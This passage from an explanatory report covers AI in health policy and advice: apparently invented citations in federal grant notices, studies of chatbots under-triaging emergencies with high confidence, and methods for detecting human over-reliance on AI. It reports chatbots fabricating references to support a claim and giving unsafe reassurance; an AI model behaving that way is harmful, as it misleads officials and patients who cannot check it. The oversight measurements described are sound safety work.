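A year later, the same department had trouble with a much shorter list of sources. The Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program pays local governments and charities to run sex education. Congress reserves about 75% of the money, known as Tier 1, for repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective. The rest, Tier 2, pays for testing new approaches. In June 2026, the department issued funding notices for both tiers that required abstinence education and "body literacy", meaning an understanding of how a healthy body works. The notices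 claimed that girls who learn body literacy are much more likely to remain abstinent.

Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex-education organisation sued. Democracy Forward's *Plaintiffs' Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed on behalf of all four, includes a sworn account of how a legal assistant looked up all seven articles cited in the notices. She searched the web for each author, title and journal, and found exact matches for two articles. For the others, she checked the listed journal issues or the publisher's website, then searched the authors' lists of publications.

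| Article cited | What she found |
|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues, on unintended pregnancy | Not in the journal issue or on Hall's CV |
| Polis and Zabin, on fertility knowledge | A similar title in a different journal |
| Manhart and colleagues, on sexual partners "among adolescents" | A similar title in a different journal, about people aged 18 to 39 |
| Klaus, on abstinence among at-risk youth | Not on the publisher's website or in Klaus's listed work |
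| Sinai and colleagues, on fertility-awareness methods | Not in the journal issue |
| O'Donnell, on defining health promotion | Exact match |
| Hebert-Beirne and colleagues, on a pelvic health curriculum | Exact match |

The evidence is strongest for the journal articles, because each issue has a complete index. The Klaus item was supposedly a pamphlet published by a campaign group in 2004, and something that old could be missing from a website. Still, all five doubtful references appeared in the Tier 1 notice, where the law required proven programmes. The only other article cited there was O'Donnell's, which is about what "health promotion" means.

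On 19 August 2026, Judge Christopher Cooper temporarily blocked the new policy, calling it "likely arbitrary and capricious". HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026) reports that he wrote that two of the seven articles appeared to be entirely invented and three others were not in the journals named. He called references that don't exist or don't support the claim "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

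This is a remark about the type of error, not a finding that anyone at the department used AI. The legal problem would be the same if an employee had made up the references. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) forbids the department to carry out the policy while the case continues, but contains no instruction about AI. The headline of Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) is therefore wrong. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) argues that the bad citations appeared where the law required evidence and the department had none. That fits the pattern, but it doesn't establish how the references got there. Accounts of this case haven't mentioned any equivalent of the "oaicite" text in the MAHA report, so the evidence of AI use is weaker here.

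The ruling also rested on grounds other than the footnotes. In a statement, Public Citizen, whose lawyers represent three of the plaintiffs, quotes Cooper as saying that teaching teenagers to avoid pregnancy without discussing unprotected sex defies common sense and scientific evidence. He accepted that the department may form its own views on teen pregnancy, but said it may not impose unreasonable or unexplained conditions on grants.

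The ruling had limited practical effect. Cooper did not restore the more than 50 grants that the department had cancelled in June, because another court probably has to decide that issue (Langreo, 2026, *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program*). The department had argued that the suit was premature and that the plaintiffs had no standing to challenge the new conditions. Filings listed by Georgetown Law show that the two sides were still arguing over the programme's funds in mid-September.

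Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026) reports that in May, Judge Colleen McMahon criticised how the Department of Government Efficiency had used ChatGPT when deciding which humanities grants to end. She also found the cuts unconstitutional.

### What AI can add to an evidence review

Despite these failures, agencies may still have good reasons to use AI in drafting. People can also die when a safety rule arrives three years late. Agencies can use a model to compare a long draft with existing regulations and find where two sections define the same term differently, which people do slowly and badly. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that it makes sense for agencies to try these tools, with a lot of scepticism.

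The best case for AI comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers search for every study on a question, screen out the irrelevant ones, extract the data and combine the results. Many health guidelines depend on these reviews, which can each take a year or more. Cao, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, tested a system that screens studies and extracts their data. It kept 96.7% of the relevant studies, compared with 81.7% for human reviewers. It extracted data correctly 93.1% of the time, compared with 79.7% for people. They then used it to repeat and update 12 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for its reviews of health evidence, in two days. They estimated that the same work would have taken people about 12 work-years. In a typical review, the system also found two eligible studies that the original reviewers had probably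 missed.

The team that built the system also ran the test, and a medical question with published trials is more clear-cut than a question about pipelines. About 7% of the data the system extracted was wrong. But people did considerably worse, so requiring them to work without AI would have made these reviews less complete.

The system selected from a list of real papers, so it had little opportunity to invent any. A chatbot, by contrast, may be asked for a reference to support a sentence that is already written. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told Tuquero that models asked for references often make something up if they find no exact match, "especially if prompted to support a specific point". An agency can avoid much of this danger by collecting the evidence before a person or model writes the conclusion.

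In a 2025 joint position statement, Cochrane and three other organisations that produce evidence reviews said that reviewers may use AI but remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. Reviewers must be able to show that AI does not undermine the review's methods, and they must report any use in which it makes or suggests a judgement. Had the MAHA report met that standard, readers would have known whether AI had chosen its sources without having to look for clues in web addresses.

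### Checks for invented and misread sources

Finding an invented source requires patience but little expertise. The legal assistant who found five doubtful references out of seven in the teen pregnancy case was an experienced citation checker, not a health researcher. Anyone who had properly looked up any three of the seven would have found at least one doubtful reference. Software can do most of this work for every footnote in a long report, so agencies have no good reason to check only a sample.

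Finding a real source that the draft has misread is harder, because the reference passes all of those tests.

| Check | Invented source | Real source misread |
|---|---|---|
| Open the link or DOI | Often caught | Missed |
| Compare the title, authors and journal with the publisher's index | Caught | Missed, unless the draft has changed the title |
| Read the abstract | Caught, because there is none | Sometimes caught |
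| Compare the relevant passage with the draft's sentence | Caught | Usually caught by someone who knows the subject |
| Ask the cited author | Caught | Usually caught |

Opening links is the weakest way to check citations. HealthDay reported that at least 21 of the MAHA report's links led to dead pages, but real pages also move or disappear. A working link may lead to the wrong paper, so the checker also has to compare the paper's details with the citation.

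The Manhart reference shows why a near match needs particular care. The real title refers to "Urban 18-39-Year-Olds", while the department's version refers to "Adolescents", which suits a notice about teenagers much better. A hurried checker who found the real paper might correct the journal's name and move on. The citation would then be genuine but still wouldn't support the claim, and the next reviewer would have less reason to check it.

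Researchers can spot misuse of their work that a reference check would miss. When NOTUS asked Harold Farber, a lung specialist named as first author of the nonexistent asthma paper, he said the claim it was cited to support overgeneralised his research. Looking up the reference would have shown only that the paper didn't exist.

None of these checks will reveal a relevant study that the draft leaves out. To find such omissions, someone has to search the evidence separately, preferably before reading the draft and learning its conclusions.

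## Members of the public who follow AI health advice alone

A woman at home who asks a chatbot whether her chest pain needs an ambulance may have nobody to ask about its answer, whereas an official who doubts a reference in an AI draft can ask a colleague to look it up. She has full authority to ignore the advice but little else that oversight requires.

A person without medical training who follows a chatbot's health advice alone can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. She is also the chatbot's main source of information, and she may leave out the most important symptom because she doesn't know it matters. Nobody else checks the answer, as a second radiologist or an agency's lawyer might. If the advice harms her, no hospital or health agency has a record of it.

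*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on when to seek care, cites a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. George Washington University's *New Studies Raise Red Flags About Using AI Chatbots for Medical Advice* (2026) reports another survey, which found that about 14 million Americans had skipped seeing a provider because of a chatbot's advice. These polls suggest that people act on the advice, but they do not show whether it was bad. Some of the 14 million presumably had minor illnesses, such as colds, and did not need to see a provider.

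### How people did with a chatbot's help

The best evidence on what people do with such advice comes from a randomised experiment by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Between August and October 2024, they gave 1,298 adults in the UK up to two of ten written scenarios, each describing an illness as if the participant had it. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

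The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in at most 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

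The transcripts show where the models' knowledge got lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points, on average, when users rather than researchers described the problem to the AI. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. Seven of those 16 users added more symptoms later.

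Accuracy fell by at least another 34 percentage points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

Participants often passed over correct suggestions and couldn't tell which ones to trust, so the problem isn't simply over-reliance. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room, and neither had any way to know that someone else had received the opposite advice.

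The participants in Bean and colleagues' study were not ill, and real pain or fear might make people describe their symptoms more carefully or less. The models are also two years old, but better exam results from a newer model would not show that its users do better. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions while people using it scored below 20% on the same conditions. A language model playing the patient was also a poor substitute for the participants. It did better than they did, and its success at naming conditions in a given scenario did not predict theirs.

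### ChatGPT Health in an emergency

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the software's output without involving patients. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. The researchers tested it between 9 and 11 January, when it used the gpt-5-mini model. They wrote 60 short cases and presented each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether somebody had downplayed or exaggerated the symptoms. For each of the 960 messages, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department immediately.

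Four of the 60 cases were clear emergencies, and they produced 64 answers. In 33 of those answers (52%), ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient, advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they needed more urgent care. The four cases covered only severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes acid build up in the blood. In a separate analysis, the researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis.

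| Emergency | Under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| Four textbook emergencies | 0 of 128 |

Including the textbook emergencies lowers the failure rate from 52% to 17%. Neither number is an estimate of how often the software fails real patients, because that depends on which emergencies they have. The failure on asthma is still worrying. In one case, ChatGPT Health pointed out an early sign that the patient was not breathing adequately, then argued that it didn't prove immediate danger.

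Remarks from friends or family also influenced the advice, but only in borderline cases, where doctors considered two neighbouring levels of care acceptable. When a remark was added, such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious, 13.3% of recommendations shifted, compared with 3.3% without one. Slightly more than half of the shifts were towards less urgent care, and nearly all recommendations made after such a remark stayed within the acceptable range. The effect is modest, but it matters for someone who has nobody else to check the advice. A woman who tells the chatbot that her husband isn't worried may take its answer as independent support for his view, even though his view helped to produce it.

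More medical data did not reliably make the advice safer. Adding test results and vital signs raised overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, but under-triage of the emergencies also rose from 47% to 56%, a difference that could be chance. In one case, a patient had thought about taking an overdose. A crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only his symptoms, but in none when it included normal laboratory results. Since July 2026, US users have been able to connect their medical records and Apple Health data to the chatbot, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). These data may fill gaps in what patients report, but reassuring results could also distract from an urgent symptom.

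### How far the 52% depends on the test

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues was "a misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT performs in practice. eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* reports that, according to the company, people are meant to have a continuing conversation with the tool, in which they can ask questions and add details. The test allowed only one message and required a single choice.

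Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested part of this objection. They gave one version of each of the same 60 cases to six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original instructions, the models under-triaged the four emergencies 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the rate was 50%. With the same rewritten cases but a required one-letter answer, it was 21%.

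The free answers were often less dangerous than the 50% suggests. All those scored as under-triage recommended same-day care, and many told the patient to go to an emergency department if, for example, her blood sugar was above a certain level. The scoring had no category for such advice, so it counted as a recommendation to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A clinician who reviewed some of the answers also disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department.

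The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so they can't show that its advice was safe. Conditional advice also requires the patient to take a measurement, interpret it correctly and act on it. Bean's participants had trouble with the easier task of choosing from a short list.

Bean and colleagues had already allowed the kind of conversation OpenAI describes, and chatbot users still did no better than the control group. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that this experiment used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company has since fixed some of the problems. That may be true, but showing it would require repeating the experiment with ordinary people and a current model.

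Later tests of chatbot answers show that models still miss emergencies, at different rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared answers to questions about breathing problems. Of 50 high-risk answers from each model, four from ChatGPT-5.5, eight from Gemini 3.5 Flash and eleven from Grok 4.1 were under-triaged. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 cases in which a chatbot under-triaged a psychiatric emergency. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 cases and in 95.6% of all rated answers, so a patient could not have used the ratings to spot the mistakes.

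News reports can make old results look current. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes an audit of five chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The researchers asked their questions in February 2025, so the result is weak evidence about any model released since.

### One error that reaches many patients

Even if a chatbot makes no more mistakes than doctors do, its mistakes may be distributed differently. Suppose that 100,000 people ask about an illness whose recommended treatment has changed, and that each adviser has a 5% chance of still giving the old, harmful advice. They either consult 1,000 doctors, with 100 people per doctor and each doctor's errors independent of the others', or all ask the same chatbot.

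| | 1,000 doctors | One chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of people given the old advice | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| What is likely to happen | Between 3,000 and 7,000 people get it | Nobody gets it (95% chance) or all 100,000 do (5% chance) |
| Average number who get it again if they ask a second doctor, or the chatbot again | 250 | 5,000 |

The first answer causes the same average harm in both cases, but a second opinion corrects most of the doctors' errors and none of the chatbot's. The chatbot also creates a small chance of a very large failure. The contrast is less sharp in reality because doctors share textbooks and training, so their errors are partly shared too. Chatbots can also give different answers to similar questions, as they did for the two people with the brain bleed.

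Asking a different chatbot may not help much. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that researchers published papers about a disease they had made up, and stated in one of them that it was invented. Within weeks, chatbots were describing the disease to users as real. The asthma case shows a similar problem. When the patient had symptoms only, ChatGPT Health recommended an emergency department in one of 16 answers, and the six models from three companies did so in four of 12 under the original instructions. If emergency care was the right advice, a worried patient could have asked several chatbots, received the same wrong answer, and mistaken their agreement for confirmation.

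Government chatbots can spread errors with official authority. The White House launched one, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. According to Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, it bases its answers on official sources, and its developers had help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. On launch day, Health Secretary Kennedy said that AI could give patients a second opinion better informed than any doctor in the country. Gounder (2026), a physician and CBS correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects for *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. She found that it got some right and some wrong.

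This was a small journalistic test in which one person chose the questions and judged the answers within about a day of the launch, so it can't establish an error rate. Gounder also noted that the health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. Relying on official sources should make invented references less likely, but Kennedy's department has published documents that cite nonexistent studies, and a chatbot that repeats an official error would pass it on to everyone who asks.

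A central system is also easier to correct than 1,000 doctors, whose habits no health agency could change overnight. The US government's chatbot, America.gov, at first contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including his claim to have won the 2020 election. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported on 1 October that the chatbot had stopped answering certain political questions. A similar change could remove a dangerous answer about asthma, or a correct one, for every user overnight.

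### People who have no doctor to ask

Whether a chatbot helps someone depends on what they would do without it. Bean's control group could read the National Health Service website and see a doctor without paying. A person who can't afford an appointment, or who can't understand health advice in the local language, may have no comparable source. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, accept that a chatbot may be the only affordable medical advice such people have. A chatbot can also explain a diagnosis again in simpler words and answer questions at night. In the KFF poll, 36% of people who used AI for health advice said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately.

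The people with the most to gain from AI health advice may also get the worst advice. DeVerna and colleagues cite 2024 research that found chatbots answer health questions substantially less accurately in other languages than in English. They also worry that cheap chatbots will weaken the incentive to provide human care in poor areas. That is plausible, but they don't measure this effect, and people who need advice immediately can't wait for a new clinic to open.

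Experts disagree about what to tell patients. The patient-safety specialist Ranji, in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, advises them not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage for now. He points out that clinicians train for years to draw a diagnosis out of incomplete and disorganised information, a task that chatbot users have to do themselves. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that Ramaswamy's team doesn't think people should give up AI health tools, but advises anyone with worsening or worrying symptoms, such as chest pain or shortness of breath, to seek care directly. The team's advice seems better because it keeps the chatbot for questions where a mistake would do little harm, although it won't help someone who mistakes a dangerous symptom for a harmless one.

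AI can widen access to health advice without leaving patients alone with the software. In India, nurses at the charity Noora Health answer more than 50,000 medical queries a month over WhatsApp from people caring for mothers and newborn babies. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the service finds the urgent ones. A language model picks out symptoms from each message, and fixed rules then determine whether they indicate an emergency. Nurses can flag missed emergencies and false alarms.

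Noora's system has triaged 152,421 queries and marked 18.7% as emergencies. Jagga and colleagues report no increase in missed emergencies compared with the earlier system. Most of these researchers work for Noora, and they can count a missed emergency only if a nurse notices it. Even so, Noora has an ongoing measure of its errors, and health agencies have no such measure for consumer chatbots.

### Harms that leave no record

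A 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet asked ChatGPT for help, then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. Bromide poisoning put him in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned about ChatGPT only after days of treatment, once he was well enough to explain what he had done. They could not retrieve the conversation, so they never found out exactly what advice it contained.

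DeVerna and colleagues use this case to argue that health authorities can't see the harm that chatbots do. Bad advice from a doctor usually leaves a trace in the patient's chart. When a drug injures people, doctors can report it to a regulator, and the reports may reveal a pattern that no single doctor could have noticed. Only the user and the company can see a chatbot's advice. The user may not realise that it was wrong, because a false reassurance reads as smoothly as a true one. If she gets a late diagnosis months afterwards, she may never connect it with the conversation.

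This gap is more serious when the same error affects many people. If one error delayed treatment for 500 people in a year, and they were spread randomly across 5,000 emergency departments, about 90% of the departments would see none of them and most of the others would see only one. Patients come in late for many reasons, so no doctor would have reason to suspect the chatbot. A regulator that received all 500 reports, each noting that the patient had asked the same chatbot, could find the error quickly.

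The argument shows that nobody outside the companies can measure the harm well, but the harm could still be small. Without records, outsiders also cannot count the people whom a chatbot persuaded to go to hospital in time. Calling the harm invisible is a little too strong, since users can often reopen their old conversations, and some cases reach newspapers or courts. But these cases are a poor sample, because they include only people who survived and suspected the chatbot, or whose relatives checked and suspected it.

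DeVerna and colleagues want users to have a right to their own health conversations, and companies to report harmful ones for investigation, as drug makers do with side effects. Because they don't expect companies to report fully against their own interests, they also call for independent researchers to have access to the systems. That access would expose very private conversations to more people, so the rules would have to limit who could see what. Hospitals could start more simply, without any company's cooperation, by asking patients who seek care late whether they consulted a chatbot first and recording the answer.

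## Signals that reveal over-reliance

A hospital or transport agency can record what its own AI systems advised and what its staff did next, whereas outsiders rarely see what advice a chatbot gave a patient. The simplest measure from those records is the agreement rate, the share of outputs that staff accept, but it is very weak evidence of whether staff check the outputs.

### Why agreement is a weak signal

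Suppose an AI system reads 10,000 screening images and gets 500 of them wrong. A reviewer accepts 98% of the correct outputs and catches 60% of the wrong ones. She accepts 9,310 correct outputs and 200 wrong ones, an agreement rate of 95.1%. A year later, she catches only 20% of the wrong outputs, so she accepts 400 of them and her agreement rate is 97.1%. Twice as many of the system's errors reach patients, but agreement has risen by only two points because just 5% of the outputs are wrong.

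A manager might even welcome the rise, because harmless changes could also cause it.

| What changed | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 500 | 200 | 190 | 95.1% |
| The reviewer catches 20% of errors, down from 60% | 500 | 400 | 190 | 97.1% |
| The system's error rate falls from 5% to 1.55% | 155 | 62 | 197 | 97.1% |
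| The reviewer stops rejecting correct outputs | 500 | 200 | 0 | 97.0% |

The reviewer's overrides would not show whether she had become careless or the system had improved. She overrules the system 290 times in either case. She is right in 100 of those overrides if she has become careless and in 93 if the system has improved, so even an auditor who examined every one could hardly tell the difference.

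Rechecking the outputs the reviewer accepted would show whether she had become careless or the system had improved, but nobody has an obvious reason to look at them again. In a random sample of 200, a second expert would find about eight errors in the first case and about one in the second. An organisation that can do only one audit should therefore sample the outputs its reviewers approve.

### Measures based on known errors

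A reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate, so the catch rate needs to be read alongside the wrongful rejection rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. In the example, the wrongful rejection rate is 2% throughout.

Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, or how well someone tells wrong outputs from correct ones:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful rejection rate)

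The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(2%) is about −2.05. A reviewer who rejects wrong and correct outputs equally often has a d′ of 0. In the example, d′ starts at 0.25 + 2.05, or about 2.3, and falls to −0.84 + 2.05, or about 1.2.

This helps distinguish a reviewer who can no longer spot errors from one who has become reluctant to overrule the system. A reluctant reviewer rejects fewer outputs, both correct and wrong. If her catch rate fell to 39% and her wrongful rejection rate to 0.5%, her d′ would still be about 2.3. Her manager might then ask what makes overruling unpleasant instead of sending her for training. But she would miss about 300 errors instead of 200, so a steady d′ does not mean patients are safe. The formula also assumes that the reviewer's doubts about correct and wrong outputs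 follow bell curves of equal width, which nobody can verify from two rates.

Neither rate shows whether the AI caused a mistake, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without it. A third measure, switching to wrong advice, comes closer. It is the share of cases in which the reviewer adopts the system's answer, out of all those where she was right at first and the system was wrong. This requires recording her judgement before she sees the advice, as in the pathology experiment on tumour cells. A hospital could do this for a random sample of cases, since doing it for every case would take up much of the time the AI saves.

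Someone must first decide what counts as an error in a language model's output, which Ibrahim and colleagues point out can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. A draft guideline may contain 200 sound statements and one dangerous dose, and a reviewer who fixes three commas but misses the dose would still be recorded as having corrected it. Counting the serious errors in each draft therefore makes more sense than counting the drafts that somebody edited.

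### How many errors a measurement needs

A catch rate based on ten errors is mostly noise. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p, measured on n wrong outputs, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

As a system improves, it becomes harder to find out whether people are still checking its outputs, because there are fewer errors for them to catch. Estimating a catch rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points requires about 96 wrong outputs. At a 5% error rate, the organisation would need about 1,900 cases for which it knows the right answer. At a 1% error rate, it would need about 9,600.

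Large changes are easier to detect. With 23 wrong outputs before and 23 after, an organisation has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 20%. But even 23 errors may take a long time to collect, and in cancer screening the right answer may not be known for years.

### Reliance drills

An organisation can avoid the wait by planting errors itself. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose doing this regularly. They compare it to phishing simulations, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails. One of their examples is a clinic where AI drafts replies to patients' emails and doctors edit or approve them. A drill there might run as follows:

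1. The investigators choose an error that matters and that a doctor would avoid if she wrote the reply herself. For example, a draft might assure a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin that ibuprofen is safe. They can edit the draft by hand or instruct the model to make the mistake.
2. They assess what could go wrong, and decide whether to run the drill during real work or in a separate test. They might let doctors suspend drills during an emergency.
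3. They slip the altered draft in among ordinary ones without warning and record whether the doctor corrects it. The clinic's software should hold the reply even if she presses "send".
4. They check that no false information reached a patient and correct any that did.
5. They explain the drill to the doctor. If she missed the error, they start with a warning and move on to training if the problem persists. If many doctors miss errors, the clinic may have to change how it uses the AI or stop using it.

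Convincing errors are easy to produce. Hunter and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini about a patient with an unusual heart sound. The model usually named the true cause, a hole between two chambers of the heart. When they told it to mislead its user, it attributed the sound to a narrowed valve and gave a plausible explanation.

Scoring is harder. In another of their examples, medical students pass a drill only if they report every mistake. A student who catches 80% of errors would fail a drill with three errors about half the time. An investigator should also give the same cases to similar staff without AI advice. If those staff also get the cases wrong, the cases are difficult, and the drill has not revealed over-reliance.

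Hunter and colleagues report no results from an actual drill. Airport security is the best place to look for evidence that planted tests can work.

### Threat images at airports

In June 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of guns and other weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a weapon, the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. Screeners also see weapons more often with this system, which should help them notice weapons.

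In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. They wanted to know how many tests a screener must take before her score is reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups, but they recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for an individual.

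| Reliability | Tests per screener, first six months | Tests per screener, last six months | Average over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

They found that a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, described how reliability grows. If a test with reliability r becomes k times as long, then:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

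Going from 0.7 to 0.8 therefore takes 1.71 times as many tests, or 159 instead of 93.

The number needed doubled over the four years because screeners were finding more of the planted weapons. Once most of them scored around 90%, it was hard to tell good screeners from excellent ones. They may have either become better at the job or learned to recognise the images, and the data can't show which. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

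The scores did predict performance in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of finding the item. However, screeners found only 79% of these items, a lower share than of the planted images. A drill can therefore show who checks more carefully, or whether a team is getting worse, but it may overstate how many real errors people catch.

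An earlier study, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), found that screeners' scores were reliable for checked luggage but not for cabin bags. The checked-luggage system showed complete images of pre-recorded bags. Such a system can also show harmless bags and count how often screeners wrongly report them. The later study had no usable data on false alarms, so a screener who reported almost every bag would have had a nearly perfect score.

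Those screeners also searched the bags without automated explosive detection. The results support using planted tests to measure vigilance, but they don't show how well such tests would detect over-reliance on AI.

### What can go wrong with a drill

The most obvious danger is that a planted error harms someone. Health services can reduce this risk by inserting old cases with known outcomes, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, because no patient is waiting for the result. However, no carmaker could responsibly make a car on the road ignore a stopped lorry to test whether the driver was paying attention, so driving drills belong in simulators or on test tracks. Hunter and colleagues say the same of nuclear command, where they think live drills would always be too dangerous.

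Drills can also teach people to dismiss real problems. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted image. Similarly, a doctor who noticed a bizarre AI draft might think it was another drill and not report a real fault. Staff should have to report every error in the same way, whether or not they suspect a test.

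Some staff will resent being tricked. Hunter and colleagues expect that drills could make employees anxious or push them towards AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. Staff might also overcorrect and reject good advice, so the organisation should measure the wrongful rejection rate after each round of drills. Penalties probably make these problems worse. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, which gives screeners a reason to learn what the fictional weapons look like.

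Learning to recognize planted errors may not be hard. In a study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of the planted images unrealistic. AI drills could have the same weakness if every planted error is a wrong dose, or if altered drafts take a second longer to appear. People would then catch the drills but miss the system's own errors. The best protection is to copy errors the system has made and retire each one after a few uses.

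### Signals from everyday work

Organisations can also watch for over-reliance without planting anything. Everyday signals are cheap and continuous, but each has other possible causes.

Gaze can show that someone is not looking, but not that they are thinking about what they see. The San Antonio driver's monitoring system rated him attentive in the last five seconds before the crash. In Taib's mammography study, readers missed far more cancers with AI, although their eyes paused nearly as often as without it. Looking away also doesn't always mean inattention, since a driver may be checking a mirror.

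Review time has a similar weakness. An official who approves a 12,000-word draft after three minutes has not read it, because most people would need about 48 minutes. When a review is long enough for the official to have read the draft, its length is unclear evidence. An expert may be fast because the case is easy, and a slow reviewer may have been away from the desk. If managers set a minimum time, staff can meet it by leaving the document open.

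Overrides may fall because the system has improved, the cases have become easier, or managers have begun to discourage overrides, as some did in Poland's employment offices. Comparing reviewers who are randomly assigned similar cases helps, because if one overrules the AI a quarter as often as her colleagues, the software can't explain the difference.

Tests without AI can show whether people are losing the ability to check it. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, suggest repeating such "AI-off" tests and calculating a drift rate:

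drift rate = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) / time between tests

A radiologist who scored 84% in January and 80% in July would have a drift rate of −8 points a year. But if each test contained 100 images, the four-point drop could easily be due to chance. A harder test, tiredness or lack of effort could also explain it, and the disagreement between the colonoscopy studies shows how hard it is to rule out such causes.

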